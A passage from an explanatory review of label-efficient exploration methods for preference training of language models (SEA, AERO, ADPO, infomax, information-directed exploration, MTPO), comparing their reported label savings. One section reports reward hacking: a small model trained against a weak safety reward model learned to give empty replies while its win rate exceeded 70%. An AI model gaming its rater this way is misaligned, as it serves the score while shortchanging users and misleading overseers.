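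In results averaged over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling did best. With roughly 3,000 labels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that used a single reward estimate, and it worked best at low temperatures. The researchers plot how many labels Boltzmann exploration and infomax needed but do not give exact numbers.

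Using fewer labels requires sampling more responses. At 100 candidates per label, 3,000 labels take 300,000 sampled responses, while passive exploration needs only 60,000 for 30,000 labels. The trained system also takes a lot of compute to use, because it samples another 100 responses for every answer.

The factor of ten also depends on where we measure it. The win rates of all four rules levelled off, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the small reward networks. On a nearly flat curve, a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels. The researchers suggest that the advantage could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, but their experiment stopped at tens of thousands, and they say their plots are not conclusive.

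### Selection while the policy learns

If the language model is fixed, even a perfect reward model can only select from responses the language model already tends to generate. SEA (sample-efficient alignment), a method from Liu and colleagues, instead updates the language model after each batch of labels and draws the next candidates from the updated model. It generates 20 candidates per prompt and scores them with an ensemble of 20 small networks.

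SEA chooses the first response by Thompson sampling. For paid raters, it then adds the response whose comparison with the first has the largest variance in preference probability. In the ice example, it compares A with C if it draws member 2 or 3 for the first response, and C with B if it draws member 1. It never compares D with E, because no member gives either of them the highest score.

After the first 1,000 samples, the rater labels about 70% of the pairs, and randomly chosen members of the ensemble label the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the rater's, so its own mistakes don't enter its training data.

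The researchers tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts with models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They allowed up to 50,000 labels from a simulated rater and ran each experiment three times. SEA beat passive online training at every size and with three different training losses. They reported a two- to fivefold improvement in label efficiency. In a test with the smallest model, actively choosing pairs improved performance even without the ensemble's labels, and adding those labels improved it further. When they kept the policy fixed, as in the Gemini experiment, performance stopped improving once the reward model had converged.

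The SEA paper also compared its rule with double Thompson sampling and with a rule that, much like infomax, selects comparisons only by their uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses during training, and the uncertainty rule showed the worst. But SEA's rule produced the best final policy, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling.

This seems to contradict the Gemini experiment, where double Thompson sampling beat infomax. The results probably differ because the labels were used differently. In the Gemini experiment, they were used only to train a reward model to pick the best of 100 responses. In SEA, they also train the policy directly, and Liu and colleagues argue that DPO learns little from two responses of similarly high quality. A rule that works well for fitting a reward model may therefore need changing when the same labels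 train the policy.

### Choosing the prompts

Both methods take prompts as they come. A developer who pays for labels can choose the prompts too, and some prompts have much more to teach. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, rate each response by its Borda value, the chance that it beats a randomly drawn response to the same prompt. Their method estimates an upper and a lower limit for this value and gives each prompt the score

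$$\alpha(x) = \max_y \overline{f}(x,y) - \max_y \underline{f}(x,y),$$

where $\overline{f}$ is the upper limit and $\underline{f}$ the lower one. Suppose one prompt has two responses with Borda values of 60–70% and 55–65%. Its score is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Another prompt has responses at 40–80% and 50–60%, so its score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The method asks about the second prompt, where the best achievable result is less certain. It then compares the response with the highest upper limit with a random one.

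For smooth reward functions, the researchers prove that the policy's shortfall on its worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. The proof relies on a formal estimate of uncertainty that isn't available for a language model. Their practical version instead uses dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the probabilities change between runs. This takes less memory than an ensemble because it stores only one set of weights.

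The language-model experiments covered three models with up to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, including haikus and quiz questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and GPT-4o judged the results. Choosing prompts worked better than drawing them uniformly, especially later in training, with improvements of up to about 13%. The researchers describe these results as somewhat noisy because they had the resources for only a few runs of each experiment.

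There is also a theoretical argument against choosing prompts uniformly. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues proved that uniform choice can leave the policy a constant distance below the best one under realistic labelling budgets. Suppose, for example, that a pool contains 10,000 prompts, and what raters want for one of them can't be predicted from labels on the others. A learner that draws prompts uniformly has a 90% chance of never asking about that prompt with 1,000 labels, and an 82% chance with 2,000. It would then have to guess, and would often be wrong, so doubling the budget barely helps. A learner that can recognise the unfamiliar prompt can ask about it first.

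How much this matters depends on how we judge the policy. In the example, the shortfall stays large on the worst prompt, but the average over all 10,000 prompts hardly changes. Uniform choice is a bigger problem for a model that has to handle rare medical questions safely than for one whose developer cares mainly about typical requests.

### Skipping labels the model can predict

Another approach is to go through the prompts in order and pay for a label only when the model can't predict it. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, first analyse an algorithm for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. The algorithm asks for a label only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier labels haven't covered. The total number of labels grows roughly as

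$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. The number doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive, because the algorithm eventually stops asking. But it becomes 100 times as large if $\Delta$ is ten times smaller, and text often allows many responses of almost equal quality. The algorithm also has to know $\Delta$ in advance.

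The practical version of the method, ADPO (active direct preference optimisation), replaces the theoretical measure of uncertainty with the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. If the difference is below 1.5, meaning the model gives each response an 18% to 82% chance of being preferred, a person labels the pair. Otherwise ADPO trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

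The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 pairs. When ADPO selected a pair for labeling, the program looked up the label in the existing dataset. ADPO used 32,000 labels and reached an average score of 59.01 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. DPO with all 62,000 labels scored 58.66, and the starting model scored 57.29.

These results are weaker evidence for active selection than they first appear. ADPO was ahead on three tests and behind on the other three. Most of its advantage came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where it led by 3.6 points. On the other five tests, DPO was slightly ahead on average (62.0 against 61.7). An intermediate version of the DPO model had already reached 58.60 with only 35,700 labels. Stopping there would have saved more than 40% of the labels with almost no loss in performance.

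A further test separated the effect of selection from that of pseudo-labels. When ADPO was trained only on the labeled uncertain pairs, without pseudo-labels for the rest, it scored between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. This was slightly worse than the intermediate DPO model, which used fewer labels and no selection. The gain therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels, but they also carry risks. With a lower threshold, ADPO used only 16,000 labels and relied more on its own predictions. Its TruthfulQA score rose to 48.4, but its score on school mathematics fell to 20.4, well below the starting model's 27.9.

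### Pairs on which people disagree

A more basic weakness is that ADPO measures uncertainty with a single model, so it can't distinguish a preference that nobody has measured from one on which people are evenly split. If half the raters like a joke in a technical answer and half don't, a well-trained model will predict 50%, and ADPO will keep selecting such pairs for labeling.

An ensemble can separate the two cases. In the ice example, all three members predict that 62% of raters prefer A to B. The prediction is close to even, but the variance between members is zero, so neither infomax nor SEA would select that pair for its uncertainty. But variance estimates are imperfect, and an ensemble may need many labels before its members agree on an even split.

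Singhal and colleagues add an explicit filter to their method, AERO. For each pair, the program calculates the entropy of every member's prediction and takes the average:

$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[-p_k \ln p_k - (1-p_k)\ln(1-p_k)\big].$$

AERO drops pairs for which this average is above 0.6. When the members agree, it drops any pair whose prediction is between 29% and 71%. The average for A against B is 0.66, so AERO drops that pair. The average for A against C is 0.44, because each member's prediction is fairly confident, even though the predictions contradict one another. AERO therefore discards many of the pairs that ADPO would ask a person to compare.

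Removing the filter made only a small difference in AERO's tests, but those tests can't settle the objection because the simulated rater always gave the same answer for a given pair, so no pair was truly ambiguous. The Gemini experiment is more informative because its rater was random. Two labels on the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, less often than human raters agreed in the InstructGPT and summarisation projects. Double Thompson sampling still saved most of the labels, so noise alone does not remove the benefit. But this rater's randomness followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and human disagreement may not.

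### Sending only disputed prompts to the rater

AERO combines the ensemble of SEA with ADPO's idea of skipping labels. The policy generates 20 candidates for each of 128 prompts, and each of the ensemble's 20 members votes for its favourite. The program measures the disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

$$\mathrm{VE}(x) = -\sum_j \hat{p}_j \ln \hat{p}_j,$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the share of members that vote for candidate $j$. In the ice example, C gets one vote and A gets two, so the vote entropy is 0.64. It would be zero if all the members had the same favourite.

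The program then splits the batch at the point that best separates high scores from low ones. With vote entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, it would send the last two prompts to the rater. For these prompts, it picks one response by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the response the ensemble disagrees about most. For the other prompts, it picks the pair with the most confident average prediction and uses that prediction as the label. As in SEA, the ensemble never trains on its own labels.

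Singhal and colleagues ran each method three times on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and once on Llama-3-8B. All three had already learned to follow instructions. The small models trained on 64,000 prompts and the large one on 38,400, and a reward model rated the responses. The table gives the number of labels and the final length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, which was judged by a different model.

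| Method | Llama 1B: labels | Llama 1B: score | Qwen 1.5B: labels | Qwen 1.5B: score | Llama 8B: labels | Llama 8B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.06 | – | 10.14 | – | 29.71 |
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 8.81 | 64,000 | 12.85 | 38,400 | 40.47 |
| SEA | 45,300 | 11.54 | 45,300 | 14.23 | 27,300 | 44.36 |
| AERO | 27,300 | 11.71 | 31,500 | 15.32 | 18,300 | 44.39 |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored about the same on the two Llama models. On Qwen it scored 1.1 points higher, which is more than the variation between runs, though there were only three runs. SEA also beat online DPO on all three models, which is some independent support for SEA because a different research group ran the comparison.

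To test whether disagreement was a good way to choose prompts, the researchers chose them at random instead, sending the same average share to the rater. AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every label count measured for both, and it did better over the whole budget in all three pairs of runs. Because random selection used the same pseudo-labels and the same rule for choosing pairs, this is better evidence for selecting prompts by disagreement than ADPO's experiment provides.

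AERO sent about 46% of prompts to the rater on the 1-billion-parameter model. In single runs with fixed shares, sending only the most disputed 15% used 10,400 labels and gave a win rate of 66.2%, while sending 65% used 39,800 labels and gave 66.8%. AERO's own runs finished at 63.8% to 64.6%. These differences could be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the labels AERO collected were unnecessary. The random control used only AERO's usual share of prompts, so it doesn't show how well 15% chosen at random would have done.

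The ensemble's labels were also noisy. In a separate check, the simulated rater agreed with 76.4% of 6,381 such labels. The policy still improved, so it seems to tolerate a good deal of this noise.

### What selection costs in computing

The ensemble members in these methods are small networks that share one frozen language model, which has to read each response only once. This avoids the large amount of computing needed to train 20 separate reward models. Most of the additional computing goes into generating candidates that no rater sees.

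For the three runs on the 1-billion-parameter model, AERO generated 3.84 million responses, ten times as many as online DPO. It used about 93 more GPU-hours (160 compared with 67) and about 110,000 fewer labels (81,800 compared with 192,000). At the earlier estimate of 22 to 56 cents for comparing two short summaries, those 110,000 labels would cost between $24,000 and $62,000. The extra GPU-hours would cost less than $1,000 even at $10 each.

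The comparison would be less favourable with a very large policy, which needs much more computing to generate each response, or with another language model as the rater, since its labels are cheap. For human labels and small models, though, the computing required is a weak objection. AERO even outperformed online DPO for the same amount of computing once each run had passed about 12 GPU-hours.

### When active methods gain little

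Several active methods have lost their advantage when researchers changed the model or the rater. Liu and colleagues also tested APL (active preference learning), which selects pairs using DPO's implicit rewards. APL needed many fewer labels than passive training with the 1-billion-parameter model but performed almost the same as passive training at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small improvement at the smallest size and none at the larger ones.

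The pattern changed when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the rater. APL learned quickly at first, but passive training overtook it. XPO finished ahead of both. SEA did best with both raters. But Liu and colleagues developed SEA, and they ran APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers, so more tuning might have changed the order.

The AERO experiments gave a similar result for COPO, which adds a bonus for responses unlike those already seen. With the same number of labels, COPO scored higher than online DPO on the smaller Llama model (11.09 against 8.81) but slightly lower on Qwen (12.50 against 12.85) and the 8-billion-parameter model (38.85 against 40.47). The researchers had to adapt COPO to their setting, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

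A method can save thousands of labels by one measure and still make no detectable difference by another. On Arena-Hard, after correction for length and formatting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0 before preference training, 17.7 after online DPO, 17.2 after AERO and 15.8 after SEA, with margins of error of more than a point in each direction.

Random selection is hard to beat partly because it spreads labels over everything people ask. A program that picks the most uncertain cases can waste labels on near-duplicates, especially when it selects a whole batch before updating the reward model. Suppose 30 of the 128 prompts in a batch ask for poems, and the ensemble disagrees about whether raters like rhyme. Five labels might settle the question, but the program has already sent all 30 prompts to the rater. One remedy, used by BAL-PM, is to reward both uncertainty and variety among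 the selected prompts.

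## How many labels can better exploration save?

Asghari and colleagues make the largest published claim. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match standard offline training with 200,000. They also project that a million labels would match a billion, but that deserves much less confidence because it is extrapolated from two fitted curves.

### Four ways to train the same model

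All the runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Gemma 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. The researchers had about 200,000 training prompts and collected labels in batches of 64, so labeling each prompt once takes about 3,100 batches. They used top-5 sampling. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The win rate measures how often this rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

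They compared four methods:

- Offline RLHF is the standard pipeline, with all the labels collected on pairs from the starting policy.
- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. It trains a reward model and a policy from their original starting points on all the labels so far, and the new policy generates the next pairs.
- Online RLHF updates the reward model and the policy after every batch, without ever starting again.
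- Information-directed exploration also updates both models after every batch, but uses estimates of uncertainty to choose which pair the rater sees.

Periodic training works better with shorter periods, but each period requires training both models again. Updating them a little after every batch avoids this retraining. The best version of online policy training without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF.

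### The policy update and the affirmative nudge

For each pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that $y$ would win. The main part of the policy update is

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Without ε, this is REINFORCE with the predicted chance of winning as the reward and one half as the baseline. Another term, weighted by β, keeps the policy close to an anchor policy.

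If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of being preferred to $y'$, the signal for $y$ is +0.2. The program also processes the pair in reverse order, which gives $y'$ a signal of −0.2, so the two add up to zero. Asghari and colleagues use the term "affirmative nudge" for ε, a small positive constant added to each signal. If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.25 and −0.15.

Earlier online algorithms improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. Engineers can go back to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave worse results than adding the nudge.

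One plausible cause of the collapse is that REINFORCE treats rewards and penalties unequally. It changes a sampled token's logit in proportion to one minus the token's probability, so a signal of +0.2 raises the logit of a token with probability 0.9 by 0.02 units, while a signal of −0.2 lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.3 by 0.14. Rewarding a token makes it more likely, which shrinks later upward steps, whereas penalising it makes it rarer, which enlarges later downward steps. Penalising a response also shifts probability to other text, which may be worse and which the reward model may never have scored.

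The constant may help because of top-5 sampling. If the policy sampled from its full distribution, a constant reward would change the logits by zero on average. Suppose instead that the five permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.8, and one of them has a probability of 0.4. The sampler picks that token half the time, so the nudge raises its logit by 0.1ε on average. The logit of an excluded token with a probability of 0.01 falls by 0.01ε. The nudge therefore keeps moving probability toward tokens that the sampler can produce. This would make training more stable but the policy somewhat narrower.

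### From sixteen responses to one label

The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. Online RLHF picks two responses at random. Information-directed exploration uses infomax to pick the pair whose predictions vary most across a 100-member ensemble. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one, and the networks of all 100 members together increase the reward model's size by well under 5%.

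Asghari and colleagues illustrate the choice with a prompt that asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on it could only show which wording the rater prefers. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", where a label shows which answer the rater prefers. They chose simple, extreme examples, so most pairs will differ less clearly.

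After the rater has labelled 64 pairs, the program updates the reward model. The policy then trains on each labelled pair and on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards for the same prompt. Next, the policy generates 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, which no rater sees. For each prompt, it trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

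A batch of 64 labels therefore involves 2,048 sampled responses, or 32 per label, so 20,000 labels involve about 640,000. The rater judged only a quarter of the pairs that train the policy. The method requests labels for pairs where the reward model is uncertain, but the policy learns mostly from pairs where the reward model predicts a clear winner.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs?

The measured saving of more than tenfold compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF, so it combines the gain from updating online with the gain from choosing which pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for information-directed exploration. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, reports that periodic and online training both improve on offline RLHF but fall short of the full method.

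The periodic method can't show how much each factor contributes to the saving at 20,000 labels, because it doesn't change its policy until it has 25,600 labels. Before then, it collects the same kind of data as offline training.

Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is more useful. Both generate 16 responses per prompt and update after every batch, so neither has an advantage in sampling. However, they differ in their reward models as well as in how they choose pairs. Online RLHF computes its reward with a single linear layer on top of the language model, while the information-directed version uses a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A more flexible reward model might improve the policy even with random pairs, so a cleaner control would use random pairs with the larger network.

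Liu and colleagues also ran offline, passive online and active training on one task with the same DPO loss. Their two- to fivefold saving compares active training only with passive online training. If actively choosing pairs saved as much in the Gemma experiment, online updating and the other changes would account for a further factor of two to five. This is a rough guess, because the two experiments used different tasks, models and training algorithms.

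### Where the billion comes from

Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of offline RLHF and of information-directed exploration. Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the policy would win half its comparisons, and $b$ controls how fast it improves. The share of comparisons that the policy loses is $\tfrac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b}$, so each tenfold increase in labels multiplies that share by $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.1, ten times as many labels remove 21% of the losses. If $b$ is 0.22, they remove 40%.

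To find how many offline labels match $n_{\text{on}}$ labels collected with exploration, we set the two win rates equal:

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{off}}}\right)^{b_{\text{off}}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{on}}}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log n_{\text{off}} = \frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}}\,\log n_{\text{on}} + \text{constant}.$$

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two exponents. The two headline claims give two points on the line. Going from 20,000 to 1 million labels multiplies the online number by 50, and going from 200,000 to 1 billion multiplies the offline number by 5,000. The ratio of the exponents must therefore be about

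$$\frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}} = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2.$$

With that slope, we can fill in the rest of the line:

| Labels with exploration | Equivalent offline labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 times |
| 100,000 | 6.7 million | 67 times |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 times |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

Only the first row comes from a direct comparison, because offline training stopped at 200,000 labels. The projection extrapolates the offline results to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times as many. It extrapolates the online results less far, to a million labels, which is five times the largest number tested.

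Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors in the exponents. If the match between 20,000 and 200,000 labels is exact but the true offline exponent is 10% larger than the fitted one, the offline equivalent of a million labels falls to about 460 million. If the exponent is 10% smaller, the equivalent rises to about 2.6 billion. The line also can't hold everywhere, because it puts offline training ahead below about 2,800 labels.

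The shape of the curve also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% win rate against a fixed response requires a reward difference of about 2.9, and 99% requires 4.6. A nine-billion-parameter model may be unable to write answers that much better than its starting point, however well it has learned the rater's preferences. The saving may never reach a thousandfold if information-directed exploration levels off first. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline labels would be enough, and the ratio would be meaningless.

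Under Aouad and colleagues' formula for pairs chosen in advance, a billion offline labels would give a gain only 30% larger than 200,000 labels would. We can't determine which formula is right at a billion labels from the win rates up to 200,000.

A billion human labels for offline training would cost $220 million to $560 million at the earlier estimate of 22 to 56 cents for comparing two short summaries, so nobody is likely to collect that many. The measured saving of about 180,000 labels would be worth $40,000 to $100,000 at the same prices, if it held for human labelers.

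### The rater that trains the model also grades it

The training labels and the win rates both come from the same simulated rater. A method that learns this rater's preferences faster will score higher, even if people don't share some of those preferences.

The risk is greatest with a weak rater. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model on prompts about harmful requests, with the safety reward model Beaver as both rater and judge. They checked 16 responses at several points in training. The average length was 206 characters at first, but after 500 steps all 16 responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

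Saying nothing is a fairly safe reply to a harmful request, and Beaver is a weaker rater than one based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nothing suggests that Asghari and colleagues' policy collapsed in this way, and the examples they publish are normal answers. In one, a word problem about walking speed, the offline model makes an algebra mistake and the model trained with exploration gets the right answer. But a few selected examples can't rule out milder problems, such as a style that the simulated rater scores higher than people would. A second, independent judge would have been an easy way to check for this.

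Other groups would also find the result hard to reproduce, because Asghari and colleagues withhold some of the necessary details. This is a weakness because the online algorithm depends on a small constant to keep it from collapsing. There appears to be no published replication or test with human raters so far. The Weekly Salt considers the gain within the simulator solid but warns that the projected scaling may not hold with real raters, different prompts or stronger starting models.

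### Savings measured against different baselines

Asghari and colleagues put the label savings from earlier work at two to five times. Their own, much larger figure isn't directly comparable, because much of the earlier work measured savings against passive online training, which is a stronger baseline than offline training. A method that saves a factor of three over passive online training could save a factor of ten over offline training.

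Dwaracherla and colleagues, a team that included Asghari, had already reported a roughly tenfold saving with a fixed language model. Every method in their experiment trained its reward model on only the latest 3,200 labels, so by the time the passive baseline reached 30,000, it had dropped almost nine-tenths of them from its training data. The dropped labels still had some influence through the weights they had helped to train, but a passive learner that kept all its labels might have improved for longer, which would have made the saving smaller.

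Infomax fell far behind double Thompson sampling in that earlier experiment, yet Asghari and colleagues chose it for Gemma. The difference may depend on whether the policy keeps learning. A fixed language model keeps producing the same kinds of poor response, and infomax can keep selecting them for labeling. A policy that learns from every batch produces fewer of them, which leaves fewer bad pairs for infomax to select.

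Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues tested infomax independently in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses with 30 openly available models, used an ensemble to choose a pair, and had a large language model judge which response was better. They used the resulting dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The first column is the average of four tests, and the second is RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

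| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as significant. Infomax was therefore clearly worse than random pairs for DPO, and about as good or slightly better for training a reward model.

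This result is more consistent with the Gemma experiment than it first seems. Asghari and colleagues use infomax only to decide which labels the reward model gets, and their policy learns mainly from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduced, DRTS and DeltaUCB, also favor pairs with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws two reward estimates from the ensemble and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is plausible under the ensemble.

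Models trained with these two rules on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs, which reduces the number of labels needed by at least a factor of six. But DeltaQwen did slightly better still in the DPO test without using any labels. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Much of the saving for DPO therefore seems to come from pairing a strong response with a weak one. A single policy can't produce such a contrast as easily, because its responses to one prompt are more alike.

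This contrast doesn't provide enough information to train a good reward model, as DeltaQwen's low score in the second column shows. The saving from active selection was also much smaller for reward models, at one third. It took 40,000 actively selected labels to match the full dataset of 60,000 passively chosen pairs.

Oh and colleagues found no saving. They compared random pairs with APL, the method based on DPO's implicit rewards, in online training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their version of APL first picks the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. With GPT-5-mini as the rater on harmlessness prompts, random selection had a higher average win rate on all three models, by 3 to 19 points. With a strong reward model as the rater, the two methods' results were much closer.

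APL did have one advantage when a weak reward model supplied the labels for the small Gemma model. Random selection lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by 12 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while APL lowered them by only 0.4. APL has no ensemble and does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so its failure to save labels is only weak evidence against infomax.

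The studies use very different yardsticks:

| Study | Baseline | Labels compared | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Random pairs, fixed language model | 3,000 and 30,000 | About 10 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Passive online training | Up to 50,000 | 2 to 5 times |
| Ji and colleagues | Offline DPO | 32,000 and 62,000 | About 2 times |
| Singhal and colleagues | Online DPO | 18,300–31,500 and 38,400–64,000 | At least 2 times |
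| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | Random pairs | Up to 10,000 and 60,000 | At least 6 times |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | Passively chosen pairs | 40,000 and 60,000 | 1.5 times |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs, online DPO | Equal budgets | None |
| Asghari and colleagues, measured | Offline RLHF | Under 20,000 and 200,000 | Over 10 times |
| Asghari and colleagues, projected | Offline RLHF | 1 million and 1 billion | 1,000 times |

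None of these studies collected new labels from people, and the saving listed for Ji and colleagues probably owes little to active selection.

The extra computation that active selection needs varies as much as the savings do, and it is least where training already needs a large pool of responses. Oh and colleagues found that one cycle of collecting data and updating the policy took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random pairs, because APL has to generate and score extra responses. In the Gemma experiment, online RLHF already generates 16 responses per prompt for the policy to learn from, so choosing the pair adds little computation beyond running the small ensemble networks.

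## What changes when another language model plays the user or the rater?

In most of the experiments so far, the policy's response ended the episode and a language model supplied the labels. A language model can also play the user. It replies to the policy's response, the policy answers, and a judgement may come only several turns later.

### Random replies

A user's reply is random, unlike the policy's own text, so the same response can lead to different conversations. Xie and colleagues limit their results, including XPO's guarantee, to deterministic text. They believe the DPO objective needs to be modified when outcomes are random.

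DPO relies on the best policy's log-ratio for a response being equal to the reward minus a constant. Suppose a conversation τ has $H$ turns and earns a reward $r(\tau)$ at the end. Let $s_h$ be the conversation before the policy's response $a_h$, and let $V(s)$ be the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that the policy can expect from $s$ onward. For the finished conversation, $V$ is the reward itself. The formula then becomes

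$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = r(\tau) - V(s_1) - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big]\Big),$$

where the log-ratio counts only the policy's own tokens. The sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each reply was than the policy could have expected. It is zero when text is deterministic. In a conversation, DPO ignores it and credits the policy's choices with the user's luck.

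DPO can teach a policy to prefer the worse choice when users' responses vary. Suppose an assistant can answer a vague request directly, for a reward of 1, or ask a clarifying question. A quarter of users answer the question, for a reward of 5, and the rest leave, for a reward of 0. Asking earns 1.25 on average, so it is the better choice. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a conversation with the question beats one with the direct answer only 45% of the time, because the chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 100%, however large the reward. If the reference model makes each choice half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy asks 92% of the time, but DPO trains a policy that asks 11% of the time.

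DPO's answer has some basis, since raters prefer the direct conversation more often. When outcomes are random, the policy with the highest average reward can differ from the one that wins the most comparisons, so a developer has to decide which to aim for.

### More turns, more conversations

If we distinguish ten kinds of response from the policy and five kinds of reply from the user, one exchange can go 50 ways and five exchanges can go more than 300 million ways. If a good conversation needs one particular kind of response at each of five turns, and the policy picks the right kind 10% of the time at each turn, it gets all five right in one of every 100,000 conversations on average.

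In the worst case, Xie and colleagues' coverability equals the number of possible actions raised to the power of the number of steps. It can be far lower if the policies that training could produce behave alike. Some algorithms in ordinary reinforcement learning need good coverage only of individual pairs of situation and action, but Xie and colleagues expect methods based on the DPO objective to need coverage of whole sequences, which is a stronger requirement. The two requirements are the same when the model writes a single response, so the difference matters only when someone else also contributes to the text.

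Random outcomes also make exploration slower, because one bad result doesn't show that a choice was bad. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built an agent by prompting three language models, without training them. One model keeps a written summary of what is known and unknown about the environment, another draws a plausible hypothesis from the summary, and the third acts as if the hypothesis were true. In an environment with random outcomes, the agent's regret kept growing at a steady rate when it used GPT-4o. With the stronger o1-mini, it did about as well as the classic algorithm it imitates. It still did worse in larger environments. The agent received numerical rewards from the environment, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels such exploration would need.

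### Labels on whole conversations

A clarifying question is hard to judge until the user has responded to it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses labels that compare two finished conversations with the same starting prompt. Its method, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation), looks for a Nash equilibrium without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Setting aside the KL penalty, this equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

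MTPO spreads the final judgement over the turns by estimating a value $Q(s,y)$ for each response $y$ at each point $s$ in a conversation. This is the chance that a conversation continuing from that response would beat a fresh conversation by the current policy, minus the KL penalty for the remaining turns. Each update then sets

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(s,y)},$$

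where η is the learning rate. If η is 1 and two responses have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the last factor raises the odds of the better one by $e^{0.2}$, or about 22%, in each update. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. The proof assumes that the values are known exactly, so it counts updates and not labels.

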